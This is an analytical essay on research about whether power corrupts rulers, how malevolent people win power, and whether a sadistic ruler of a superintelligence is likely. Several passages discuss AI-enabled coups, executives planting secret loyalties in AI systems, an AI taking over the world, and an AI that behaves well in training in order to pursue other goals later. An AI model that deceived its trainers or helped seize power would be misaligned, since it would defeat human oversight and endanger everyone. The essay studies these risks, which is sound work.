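Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment followed people over time. About 240 students took part, and 168 of them were leaders at some point. Beforehand, the researchers asked what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% of participants endorsed the selfish option, and the researchers announced this result to everybody. Each leader then made 15 decisions in three blocks of five. All the leaders started with one follower. Some, chosen at random, got two more followers in the second block and could choose the very selfish option in the third.

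Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option in the poll, 47% of those with low power never chose it in the last two blocks, compared with 19% of those whose power grew. For those whose power grew, the estimated chance of behaving selfishly in all five rounds of a block rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%, while for low-power leaders it stayed at around 14%. Most of the rise came in the last block, when the most lucrative option appeared, so it is again hard to tell whether leaders' consciences had weakened or the temptation had grown.

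Weeks earlier, the leaders had filled in a personality questionnaire that measured honesty. Honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty slowed the later rise in selfish choices. This is good evidence that power corrupts people rather than only revealing their character. Still, only 72 leaders gained power, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate protective effect. The effect of power did seem to depend on testosterone, and was more than twice as large in leaders with high levels as in those with low levels.

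DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, measured *moral identity*, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less selfish behaviour among those with a strong one. Power also seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more alert to moral questions and those with a weak one less alert. These results are almost exactly what the release hypothesis predicts.

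MacLellan describes an older experiment with similar results, from 2001, in which Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh had students divide work between themselves and people who weren't there. Students who saw relationships as exchanges used power to leave the absent people with more of the work, whereas those who cared about other people's needs took on more themselves.

In *Out of Control!?*, Joosten, van Dijke and colleagues (2015) asked 84 Belgian students to recall either having power or being under someone else's power, and gave some of them a task meant to exhaust their self-control. Students with a weak moral identity helped less after this task, but only if they had recalled having power. The researchers interpret this to mean that people need to feel powerful before they think they can get away with not helping. The sample was small for a result that depends on three factors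 at once, and a 2016 replication in 23 laboratories found almost no sign that a tiring task weakens self-control as this kind of research assumes.

The students in Joosten and colleagues' study scored an average of 6.2 out of 7 on moral identity. Nearly everyone says that being kind and fair matters to them, so even a "weak" moral identity may mean a fairly high score, and a future ruler would probably give the same answers. DeCelles and colleagues also studied people's sense of their own power, whereas Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders real control over other people's money. Where their findings differ on whether good character protects people from the effects of power, the experiment with real control is closer to a ruler's situation, though neither is close.

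### When power makes people kinder

Leigh Tost, Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and Hana Huang Johnson found that power can increase generosity. *As power grows, so does generosity* (Kosdrosky, 2015), a press release from Tost's university, describes experiments in which people divided resources, mostly money, between themselves and others. When participants knew that their choices would affect people in the future, those whom the researchers had made to feel powerful gave more. Tost says that powerful people feel responsible when they know that others will depend on them. The result is encouraging for future generations, who can't vote, strike or offer anything in return.

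Some evidence suggests that having no power protects people better than having a little. In *Less Power or Powerless?* (2008), Michel Handgraaf and four colleagues used a game in which one player offers to share money with another, who can do some damage by refusing. The less damage the second player could do, the worse the offers got. But when the second player had no power, the offers rose again, which the researchers attributed to a feeling of social responsibility. Smeets and colleagues' millionaires fit the same pattern, giving a little more to people who couldn't reject their offers. People may stop seeing the recipient as an opponent and start seeing someone in need once the recipient has no power to retaliate.

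Most experiments vary power only within a moderate range, so the trend could reverse at the extreme. It would be rash to count on a reversal, because a player in Handgraaf's game faces one powerless person, whereas a ruler would face billions, and most people's concern for strangers doesn't grow in proportion to their number.

Some of the disagreement may come from confusing power with related things such as status. Power means control over what happens to others, and status means having their respect. In *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025) studied helping that would not improve a person's reputation or might damage it. In experiments with 824 people, those in high-power roles were more likely than those in high-status roles to help or to prevent harm at the expense of their reputation. In a further study of 150 people,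 those who felt more powerful gave more in an anonymous dictator game, and those who felt more respected gave less.

A likely explanation is that people with power have less need to be liked. A manager who doesn't need to be liked can report a popular colleague for bullying. But the same freedom would let the manager bully people, so it supports the release hypothesis as much as it supports responsibility. Most of the comparisons were also between power and status, so they don't show whether power makes people kinder than they would otherwise be. The dictator-game result is a correlation, so something else about people who feel powerful could explain it.

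Respect still seems to matter to powerful people. *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* reports a survey of 78 American workers and an experiment with 142 people. In both, powerful people helped others less when they lacked respect, while respect made no such difference to how much people without power helped. Someone who seized the world through AI systems secretly loyal to them would have plenty of power and perhaps very little respect, at least at first.

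Another distinction is between power over others and control over one's own life. The University of Kent's *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* (2018) describes three studies of people working in organisations in Poland and the United States. Power over others was associated with aggression and exploitation, and personal control with the opposite. A high position usually brings both, which may be why senior people behave so inconsistently. An absolute ruler would have as much of each as possible, so the finding doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

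Feeling powerful at work may lead people to treat colleagues worse. An LSE blog post describes a field experiment in which researchers made people feel powerful on some workdays but not others. On the days they were made to feel powerful, participants reported treating colleagues more abusively. They also reported more rudeness from colleagues, so power may have made them quicker to notice rudeness in general, including their own.

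### Guessing what the experiment is about

Experimenters often make participants feel powerful by asking them to write a short essay about a time when they had power over somebody. This is cheap and harmless, but it reveals that the experiment has something to do with power, and almost everyone has heard that power corrupts. Participants who guess the hypothesis may act as they think the experimenters expect, or may behave unusually well to prove it wrong. Researchers call these *demand effects*.

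In *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) measured how often participants guess what a power study is about. They recruited more than 1,600 people online. Some wrote an essay about power, and others had real power or watched someone else use it. Those with real power divided five lottery tickets among five strangers and could not keep any. Afterwards, participants could earn a small bonus by picking the study's subject from a list of 18, and then had to state the hypothesis.

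After the essay, 39% guessed the study's purpose correctly, compared with 20% after the lottery tickets. Many researchers also ask participants how powerful they feel, to check that the essay has worked, but this question also reveals the purpose. Only 7% of people who had the lottery tickets and no such question guessed correctly, compared with 46% of those who had both the essay and the question.

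The hypothesis was that power makes people take more risks. People with power described themselves as about 4% more willing to take risks. But power had no detectable effect when real money was at stake, whether they were pumping up a digital balloon that might burst or choosing between a lottery and a safe sum.

Khademi and colleagues' first test didn't establish that the guessing had produced the difference in self-descriptions, and they didn't measure selfishness. Deciding who gets five lottery tickets is a very small amount of power, so their experiment may have been too weak to change behaviour. But their results are a good reason to give more weight to experiments with real control and real money. In one review they cite, more than half of the 399 experiments used essays, role-play or similar methods. The critique applies less to Bendahan and colleagues' experiment. They never mentioned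 power to the players, and they put pressure on leaders to behave well by announcing what a responsible leader should do.

### What the combined studies show

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people. In each paper, researchers temporarily made some people feel more powerful than others and compared the groups. On average, power had no significant effect on helping, giving and cooperating. Experiments that put people in a powerful role had about the same results as those that asked them to remember having one, so demand effects, in which participants act as they think researchers expect, are unlikely to fully explain the lack of an average effect.

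Individual results varied widely around this average, from about two standard deviations less generous to almost two more generous. Visibility seemed to matter a great deal. Powerful people were 0.75 standard deviations more generous than less powerful people when others could see their behaviour and 0.37 less generous when it was hidden, although the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Powerful people were also more generous, by 0.72 standard deviations, when appeals stressed what the helper would gain, but not when appeals stressed the needs of others.

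These patterns rest on few results, some of them doubtful. Only ten results were for visible behaviour. Four of the ten, including the three largest effects, seem to come from two experiments that Zhu and colleagues counted twice, once from a thesis and once from a published article. The numbers of participants and the proportions of women match exactly between the two sources. In many other rows of their table, the estimate falls outside its own confidence interval, often because a minus sign is missing or misplaced. The exact figures therefore need checking before anyone relies on them.

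If powerful people really are more generous when they can gain a reputation or some other benefit, their extra generosity would be mostly instrumental, not a sign that power makes people kinder. A ruler who needed nobody's good opinion would lose that reason to be generous. But others might still see everything the ruler did, and many people want admiration even when it brings them nothing else.

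*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding. It covers 813 samples totalling 269,534 participants and finds good support for Keltner and colleagues' theory. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, better moods and less inhibited behaviour, and mood explained much of power's influence on behaviour.

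A study that finds power has no effect on generosity and one that finds it greatly reduces inhibition can both be right, because they measure different things. In a hypothetical group of 100 people with $10 each, half would like to give $6 to a stranger and half would like to give nothing, but without power they all hold back from doing anything unusual and give $3. If power stops them from holding back, half give $6 and half give nothing, so the average is still $3 even though everyone is less inhibited.

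This purest form of the release hypothesis fits both meta-analyses, but so do other explanations. Writing an essay about power might improve people's mood and make them less inhibited without changing how generous they are. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to test whether power makes people differ more from one another, as well as whether it changes the average. DeCelles and colleagues' results suggest that power does increase these differences, and the effect of testosterone in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment is a further hint.

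### From an hour in a laboratory to permanent rule

These games closely resemble absolute power in one respect. Within the game, the followers in Bendahan and colleagues' experiments couldn't refuse, retaliate or choose another leader, and no rival threatened the leader's power.

The leaders' power covered only a few dollars and ended with the session, after which they were ordinary students again. The researchers also recorded every choice, even if they didn't know who had made it. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* cites evidence that players give much more when the experimenter watches them choose than when they are anonymous. People therefore probably act somewhat more kindly in laboratories than they would if they were sure that nobody could ever judge them. The students' need for money probably has the opposite effect.

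The trend seen with small amounts of power also may not continue all the way to total power. In the Swiss experiment, leaders' selfish choices rose from 39% to 78% as their power grew, but nobody knows whether more power would raise that to 100%. In Handgraaf's experiment, the trend reversed when the other person became completely powerless. Herd also doubts that these studies apply to secure power, because of what happens to a ruler over a long time.

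The experiment's biggest limitation is probably its short duration. Many leaders abandoned a standard they had just endorsed within fifteen decisions in one session. Over twenty years they might have got steadily worse, grown bored with taking money or become ashamed of it. The experimenters also never took the extra power away to see whether the leaders went back to their old behaviour, so it is impossible to know whether power had changed them or had only put them in a position to profit from selfishness. The distinction might matter little at first to the subjects of a ruler who never gives up power, but it would affect whether the ruler could become less selfish again once there was nothing left to gain.

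The experiments count against Glaucon's prediction that anyone who could get away with injustice would commit it. Of the 67 leaders who gained power after rejecting the selfish option in the poll, 13 never chose it in the next ten rounds, though it would have earned them money every time. The other 54 chose it at least once, for a dollar or a few dollars a round. Nobody can tell from figures like these which group a single ruler would belong to, particularly one who fought for the position instead of getting it by lot.

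## What kind of person obtains unlimited power

The students who led groups in these experiments got their power by lot, but people who seize a country have chosen to try, which most people never would. The tendency of certain kinds of people to seek and win power is called the *selection effect*. It is separate from the *corruption effect*, the change in character that the experiments were designed to detect.

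Suppose power changes nobody, and 95 people in 100 would rule kindly. If only the other five are ruthless enough to win power, every absolute ruler will still be cruel. Choosing rulers by lot would solve that problem but would not stop power from corrupting them. Hereditary monarchy is fairly close to a lottery, because the ruler is determined by birth. Herd considers it the nearest historical comparison to control of a superintelligence, and thinks that many hereditary monarchs ruled well and many ruled badly.

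Some routes to power select for certain kinds of people more strongly than others. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. Voters, boards or senior officers have usually already chosen these people, and only a few of them then choose to attempt a coup. An executive who plants a secret loyalty in an AI system has to deceive close colleagues for months, whereas the owner of a company that gradually comes to dominate the economy may never have decided to take over.

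### How common the dark traits are

Psychologists who study malevolent people concentrate on four traits, which they call the *dark tetrad*:

- *Narcissism* is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a strong need for admiration.
- *Psychopathy* is a lack of empathy and guilt, usually combined with impulsive and antisocial behaviour.
- *Machiavellianism* is a readiness to manipulate and exploit people for the sake of long-term ambitions.
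- *Sadism* is enjoyment of other people's suffering.

The traits tend to occur together. Most people have at least a little of each, so any figure for how many people are psychopaths or narcissists depends on where researchers set the cutoff.

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% were psychopaths (confidence interval 1.6% to 7.9%). The estimate fell to 1.2% in studies that used the standard checklist or a version of it. Psychologists developed that checklist in prisons, and some of its 20 items concern juvenile delinquency and broken parole. A callous person who has never been in trouble with the police, as a future ruler might well be, will score lower on it.

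Prevalence estimates for narcissistic personality disorder vary as much. *What is malevolence?* (2024), an essay about the dark traits and the long-term future, describes two ways of counting cases in one survey of 43,093 Americans. The rate is 6.2% if a diagnosis requires five of nine symptoms, at least one of which causes problems in daily life. It falls to 1.0% if every symptom has to cause distress or impairment. The stricter count leaves out narcissists who are happy as they are, who may do best in politics.

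Machiavellianism and sadism have no such clinical threshold, so the evidence comes from questionnaires. In a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries, nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people are plainly sadistic towards most others. Both figures could be right, because someone who wants an abusive stepfather to suffer may wish everyone else well. But people with unlimited power could take revenge on anyone they hated.

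### Whether leaders have more of these traits

In the same meta-analysis, psychopathy appeared in 12.9% of people sampled from organisations, compared with 1.9% of those sampled from the community. The higher figure is weak evidence about bosses, because it comes from only three studies and 668 people, many of whom weren't bosses. One study covered American managers and executives, another Australian purchasing staff, and the third an Australian advertising agency where about one worker in ten was a senior manager. The rate among university students was 8.1%, which suggests that the choice of questionnaire and sample greatly affects the result.

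*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled 92 studies and found only a weak positive link between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite. People with these tendencies were also slightly less effective as leaders. Even a weak positive link is discouraging, because organisations should screen such people out. Landay and Harms conclude that organisations fail to do this, at least with men. Women who behave the same way are penalised for it.

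The evidence about politicians is thinner. *What is malevolence?* cites a study in which candidates for German state parliaments answered six questions about dark traits and scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale. That is a large gap, but students aren't representative of the public, and the study measured people who ran for office rather than those who won. Experts also tend to rate American presidents as more narcissistic than the general population, though they judge most of them from historical records.

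Herd objects that viciousness often doesn't help, because power frequently goes to people whom others see as trustworthy and cooperative. Cameron Anderson, one of the psychologists behind the approach-inhibition theory, and three colleagues tested a similar claim in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work* (2020). They measured students' personalities and checked about 14 years later how much power each had at work. Selfish, combative people had gained no more power than anyone else. Their aggression helped them, but being less generous to colleagues held them back, and the two effects cancelled out. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (2012), O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues found that Machiavellian and psychopathic people tend to do their jobs slightly worse.

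This is good evidence that ordinary careers don't strongly favour bad people, but weaker evidence about absolute power. First, people can only reward the trustworthiness they see, and narcissists often make a charming first impression. Second, a person who controls obedient AI needs far fewer allies. Colleagues' distrust might keep a bully from becoming chief executive, but it would do little to stop a chief executive who could seize power using only AI.

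### Malevolent dictators

Past dictators had to seize and hold power by force or fraud, so they may be a better guide than managers to who would obtain unlimited power. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all showed extreme dark traits and that this made their atrocities worse. They report that Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and that Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Neither habit had much practical use. Althaus and Baumann are most worried about malevolent people with good self-control, because they avoid prison and psychiatrists and can present themselves as selfless visionaries.

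The two authors acknowledge that the link between character and harm may be partly hindsight, because historians look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. They also name people who rose within autocratic systems and ruled fairly well, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew. But they think personality matters most in autocracies, where institutions do less to restrain the leader.

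*What is malevolence?*, co-written by Althaus, adds that dark traits are compatible with sincere ideals. Stalin risked prison and death for communism before it could bring him any power. Sincerity is therefore poor evidence of kindness, and a candidate who has made real sacrifices for humanity could still be dangerous. The essay also warns that some political systems, such as North Korea's, may select so strongly for malevolence that its frequency in the population hardly matters. Revolutions and other chaotic periods may also favour ruthless risk-takers, and the arrival of superintelligence could be such a period.

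### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule combines the frequency of malevolence among candidates with the strength of selection. Let *p* be the share of candidates who are malevolent, and let *m* be how many times likelier a malevolent candidate is than any other to seize power. The share of successful candidates who are malevolent is then

*mp* / (*mp* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates (2%) are malevolent. If each malevolent candidate has a 5% chance of seizing power and each of the others has a 1% chance, we should expect one malevolent candidate and 9.8 others to succeed. About 9% of those who seize power would then be malevolent. The table shows how this share changes under different assumptions.

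| How many times likelier | 1% of candidates malevolent | 2% malevolent | 4.5% malevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Equally likely | 1% | 2% | 4.5% |
| 2 times | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 5 times | 5% | 9% | 19% |
| 10 times | 9% | 17% | 32% |
| 20 times | 17% | 29% | 49% |

If 2% of candidates are malevolent, they must be 49 times as likely as the others to win power before they make up half of the winners. Even strong selection for malevolence can therefore leave most rulers free of extreme dark traits. But modest differences at several stages can make malevolent people about five times as likely to win. This happens if they are 1.7 times as likely as others at each of three stages, which are wanting great power, reaching a position from which they could take it, and going through with it (1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7 ≈ 4.9).

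A small difference in averages can also mean a larger one at the extreme. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve, and leaders average half a standard deviation above everyone else. If 2% of the public lie beyond some dangerous level, about 6% of leaders do. So the weak links that Landay and colleagues found are compatible with a worrying number of very bad people at the top.

The trust that Herd describes could lower the factor again, even below one, and so could anything that makes decent people more willing to act. A commenter on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, the debate between Herd and cousin_it, suggested that good people might refuse to take over even if they could do it without bloodshed. Herd replied that they would probably change their minds if a reliable AI told them that the alternative was much worse. Such advice might bring better people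 into the contest, but it would also appeal strongly to a narcissist who already believed that only he could save the world.

### Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover

A willingness to seize power is evidence about the character of an AI as well as a person. Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025) compares a world seized by a person using AI with one seized by AI itself. Davidson expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does, because evolution favoured selfishness whenever our ancestors could get away with it, while developers can watch an AI closely in training and try to reward only good behaviour.

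A person or AI that takes over the world probably has worse values than the average person or AI. Davidson points out that this may count more heavily against AI, because we know less about what future systems will want.

A group with better values on average can still produce worse rulers if its values vary more and only its worst members take over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we score values on a scale where higher is better. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those below −2 take over, the humans who do so average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6.

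Davidson then gives a reason why this picture may be too harsh on AI. Whether someone seizes power depends less on their ultimate goals than on their respect for law, property and other people's freedom. An AI could lack that respect and still want people to flourish. Its takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make it cooperative, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad. Davidson suspects that a human who took over would be self-obsessed and have dark traits.

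Sadism and the desire for revenge make unlimited power worse when a human holds it than when an AI with strange goals does. Such an AI might kill everyone because people were in its way, but it would have no reason to keep them alive in pain. Some humans want their enemies to suffer and would still want it after winning.

Davidson also offers a more hopeful argument, which resembles Herd's. People with dark traits often behave badly because it gets them something, and a world leader with advanced technology and more than enough of everything has less to gain from it. This seems right about the Machiavellian, who lies and betrays people to get ahead and would already be as far ahead as possible. It applies only partly to narcissists, who would still want admiration, and hardly at all to sadists, who enjoy cruelty for its own sake.

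Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, partly because a superintelligent AI would avoid stupid and enormously harmful mistakes. A human who took an AI's advice could avoid them too. Davidson also concedes that future systems may be less kind than those of early 2025, because developers will train them more on automated tasks that reward success and less on treating people well.

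Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* first challenged its optimism about AI. They argued that a capable AI with almost any goal would behave well in training, because that is how it would get a chance to act on that goal later. Kindness during training would then be poor evidence of how the AI would use power. If they are right, Davidson's comparison holds only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

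Another commenter argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead, and most of what people want beyond food and shelter, from love to fearful obedience, requires other people. An opponent replied that no past conqueror could replace everyone. Hitler needed the cooperation of millions of Germans, but a ruler with advanced AI could make companions funnier, kinder and better-looking than any human. This repeats cousin_it's worry about favourite creatures. The first commenter still thought most people would prefer human company. That seems likely, but a ruler could satisfy that preference with a few hundred people.

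Some readers also thought that the world could recover more easily from a human ruler, who can die or have a change of heart. The reply was that such a ruler would ask the AI how to make their power permanent, and might become immortal. On balance, the comments make a good case that human takeover carries a lower risk of extinction. They answer Davidson's point about cruelty less well. One commenter even strengthened it by listing motives for hurting people that an AI would probably lack, including envy, religious dogma and ideas of justice.

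### Herd's estimates and the risk of a sadist

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd (2026) estimates that if one powerful person gains lasting control of a superintelligence, the chance of a good or very good outcome is 90–99% and the chance of a very bad one is 1–10%. These estimates exclude a lasting mediocre future, which Herd considers unlikely. Herd also says that the uncertainty is large and that better evidence is hard to find.

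In an earlier exchange, Herd had guessed that 99% of people, and about 95% of those in control of advanced AI projects, have more empathy than sadism. Herd thought that 90–99% of people with more empathy than sadism could be trusted to control the world. Multiplying these guesses gives an 89–98% chance that a random person could be trusted to do so, and an 86–94% chance for someone running an AI project.

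A commenter found the figures bewildering. They cited rough prevalences of 6% for narcissism and 4% for sadism, and estimated that 8–10% of people have at least one seriously dark trait. They also guessed that more than half of all people already have such traits or would be corrupted by this much power, and that more than half of the rest would ruin things despite good intentions. Those guesses imply less than a 25% chance of a good result.

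Herd and the commenter roughly agree on how much likelier dangerous people are to gain power. Herd's figures have people with more sadism than empathy making up 1% of the public but 5% of project leaders, which implies they are about five times likelier than others to reach that position. The commenter also guessed a factor of about five, but applied it to 8–10% of the population, which makes 30–36% of rulers malevolent. They disagree mostly about who counts as dangerous. Herd counts people who wish others more harm than good, and thinks even most psychopaths fall outside that group. The commenter also counts narcissists, who might do great damage without wishing anyone ill.

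Another reader accused Herd of wishful thinking. The reader wrote that past rulers tortured and raped for profit or pleasure, and that being willing to hurt people for a small gain is what makes someone evil. Herd replied that profit no longer matters to a ruler whose AI can produce everything, and that most people in power still have more empathy than sadism. This answers the point about profit better than the point about pleasure, because a ruler who would hurt someone for a moment's enjoyment doesn't need to be poor or frightened to do it.

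Even if Herd's figures are right, the 1–10% may matter more than the 90–99%. Call the value of a good future 1 and the value of a sadist's future −*L*. If the chance of the sadist is *q*, the expected value is

(1 − *q*) − *qL*

This falls below zero once *L* is greater than (1 − *q*)/*q*. At a 10% chance, the sadist's world has to be more than nine times as bad as the good world is good, and at 1%, more than 99 times. Anyone who thinks that intense suffering matters far more than happiness could easily accept the first figure, and perhaps the second. But a negative expected value wouldn't settle the choice, since Herd claims that the alternatives are worse.

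*L* could be very large. Althaus and Baumann point out that advanced technology might let a sadistic ruler cause suffering on an unprecedented scale, with nobody left to stop them. Such a ruler could live forever and create new minds to torment. People who study this danger call it an *s-risk*, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Sharing control among several people might limit the harm one cruel member could do.

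How much suffering a sadistic ruler would cause depends largely on what the ruler wants. Some sadists may enjoy only suffering that they can watch, and one person can't watch very much of it. Such a ruler might torture thousands of people and let billions live comfortably far away. *What is malevolence?* lists as an open question whether powerful sadists would bother to create suffering that they could never observe.

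## Whether rulers are cruel because they feel threatened

A sadist would go on being cruel in perfect safety, but many violent rulers may mainly have been frightened. Herd points out that most monarchs risked torture and death, for their families as well as themselves, if they lost their grip on power. A ruler with no rivals would face no such risk, and so would have little reason for cruelty. This argument needs two premises:

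1. Fear of losing power, and of what would follow, caused most of the cruelty of past rulers.
2. Once the fear is gone, no other motive for cruelty takes its place.

Researchers know a good deal about what rulers feared and when they turned violent. But nobody has observed a ruler with nothing to fear, so the best test of the second premise is how people have behaved when they were fairly safe from those they hurt.

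### What happens to rulers who fall

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. People inside the regime removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings toppled 32, another 30 gave in to public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. So a dictator has most to fear from people inside his own regime, and keeping the public happy won't protect him from them.

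In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) followed leaders from 164 countries for a year after they lost power, using data from 1919 to 2003. Only 8% of those who left office by the usual rules suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who were forced out. Among the leaders forced out, about 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% died.

Leaders who held more power personally fared worse. Geddes, Wright and Frantz found in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that 69% of dictators who ruled without a strong party or a unified army to constrain them suffered one of these fates, compared with 37% of those who ruled through a dominant party. Even when democracy followed, only 36% of the unconstrained dictators escaped punishment, perhaps because no surviving institution could keep a promise of immunity. This supports Herd's claim that gaining power has usually made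 a ruler's position more dangerous.

Many rulers still retire in peace. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) reports that of all the rulers outside the West who had left power since 1989, 6.5% went to jail and 2% died violently.

European monarchs were in more danger than that. The University of Cambridge describes a study by the criminologist Manuel Eisner of 1,513 monarchs who reigned between 600 and 1800. About 22% died violently, including in battles and accidents, and 15% were murdered, most often by someone who wanted the throne. That is about 10 murders for every 1,000 years of reign, which is above the death rate that counts as "major combat" for modern soldiers.

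These rulers had good reason to be afraid, but some of the danger may have come from their own cruelty. Eisner's third most common type of case is revenge by someone the monarch had insulted or injured. Unconstrained dictators may also face harsher punishment because they have done worse things.

### Repression and the threat of revolt

If fear makes rulers cruel, governments should be harsher when people challenge them. *The States Must Be Crazy* (Davenport and Loyle, 2012) reports that forty years of research has consistently found that they are. But a government can also arrest organisers before anyone protests, so a country may be quiet because its ruler is frightened. *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (Ritter and Conrad, 2016) argues that where governments do this, the amount of visible protest is a poor guide to how harshly they will respond. Ritter and Monroe (Conrad's later name)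 published a correction to the study in 2024, so its statistical results should be read with some caution.

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues found in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* that repression increases as a dictator gathers power into his own hands. cousin_it would expect this. But these dictators also face the worst fates if they fall, so Herd could explain the same finding by fear.

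The timing of purges is harder to explain by fear alone. Sudduth's *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* argues that dictators get rid of rivals when the risk of a coup is temporarily low. A dictator who has just taken power in a coup, for example, can act while the other officers are too disorganised to stop him. Sudduth's dissertation, written under the name Koga, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, found strong support for this argument in data on military purges by 438 dictators. Such a dictator still acts out of fear, because he expects the danger to return, and he could leave the officers alone if he knew that it never would.

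Rulers who have defeated their enemies often keep the secret police in case new enemies appear. *The Death and Life of State Repression*, by Christian Davenport and Benjamin Appel (2022), finds that repression seldom changes unless something disturbs the ruling group, and that democratisation does most to end it. Sanctions and foreign criticism don't seem to help. This counts against Herd's argument, because nothing will disturb a ruling group whose power is secure. Someone who used terror to win control of the world might feel safe afterwards and still never close the prisons.

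### Stalin's Great Terror

By 1930 Joseph Stalin had beaten all his known rivals for control of the Soviet Union. He had expelled Leon Trotsky from the country and removed Nikolai Bukharin from the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Seven years later he began the worst political killing of his reign. Police records list about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. Moscow gave each region a quota of people to shoot or send to camps, and many local officials asked for a larger quota. Stalin also had most of the party's Central Committee shot, though most of those killed had supported him against Trotsky and Bukharin.

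One explanation is that Stalin was preparing for war. Germany and Japan were rearming, and the civil war in Spain had popularised the idea of a "fifth column", hidden enemies who would rise up when an invader arrived. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk argues that Stalin meant to destroy any such group in advance. The choice of victims fits this explanation. The police shot about 111,000 people in an operation against supposed Polish spies, and deported some 170,000 ethnic Koreans from the region nearest Japanese territory. Stalin's private letters are also full of references to plots, which suggests he believed in at least some of them.

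Stalin may also have used the danger of war as an excuse. Artabe, Chapa and colleagues (2023), in *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression*, argue that the threat of war can either lower repression or raise it, for example by giving leaders political cover. Fear of invasion is a poor explanation for why Stalin killed three of the army's five marshals. The killings make more sense if he feared his own generals more than he feared Hitler's.

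In cousin_it's view, the Terror happened because nobody could stop Stalin. This explains how it grew so large, but not why he wanted it. Svolik distinguishes dictators whose allies can still threaten to remove them from "established" autocrats, whose allies no longer can, and notes that historians make a similar distinction between Stalin before and after the purges. If they are right, Stalin had beaten his rivals by 1930, but his colleagues could still threaten to remove him.

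Stalin's conduct once he was safe from them is therefore a partial test of Herd's argument. Recorded political executions fell from more than 300,000 in 1938 to fewer than 3,000 in 1939. But in 1940 he approved the shooting of about 22,000 Polish prisoners, and in 1944 he deported the entire Chechen and Ingush peoples. Around half a million were deported, and perhaps a quarter of them died within a few years. The population of the labour camps and colonies peaked at about 2.5 million in the early 1950s, when no colleague could have challenged him. Greater security seems to have reduced the executions without making him humane.

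Stalin also never felt safe. In his last months the police were arresting Kremlin doctors for an imaginary plot to murder Soviet leaders. The economist Ronald Wintrobe describes a "dictator's dilemma" in which people who fear a ruler hide what they think, which gives the ruler more reason to fear them. An AI that could reliably detect plots might solve that problem for an ordinary worried ruler, but someone like Stalin might start to suspect the AI or the engineers who built it.

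### Cruelty to people who pose little danger

Thomas Thistlewood, an overseer and later a landowner in Jamaica, kept a diary from 1750 until his death in 1786. He recorded floggings and elaborate humiliations of the people he enslaved. Fear explains part of this cruelty, since enslaved people outnumbered whites in Jamaica by about ten to one, and a large revolt in 1760 reached the area where he lived. But in *Mastery, Tyranny, and Desire* (2004), the historian Trevor Burnard counts 3,852 sexual acts recorded in the diary, with 138 women, nearly all of them enslaved and unable to refuse safely. Thistlewood did not commit these acts to prevent a revolt, and they earned him nothing.

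Herd argues that unless a ruler is very sadistic, he would prefer partners who like and respect him. Thistlewood probably did too. He lived for more than thirty years with an enslaved woman called Phibbah, worried when she was ill, and arranged for her freedom in his will. He exploited other women throughout that time. So a ruler could want real affection from a few people and still mistreat many others because it was easy.

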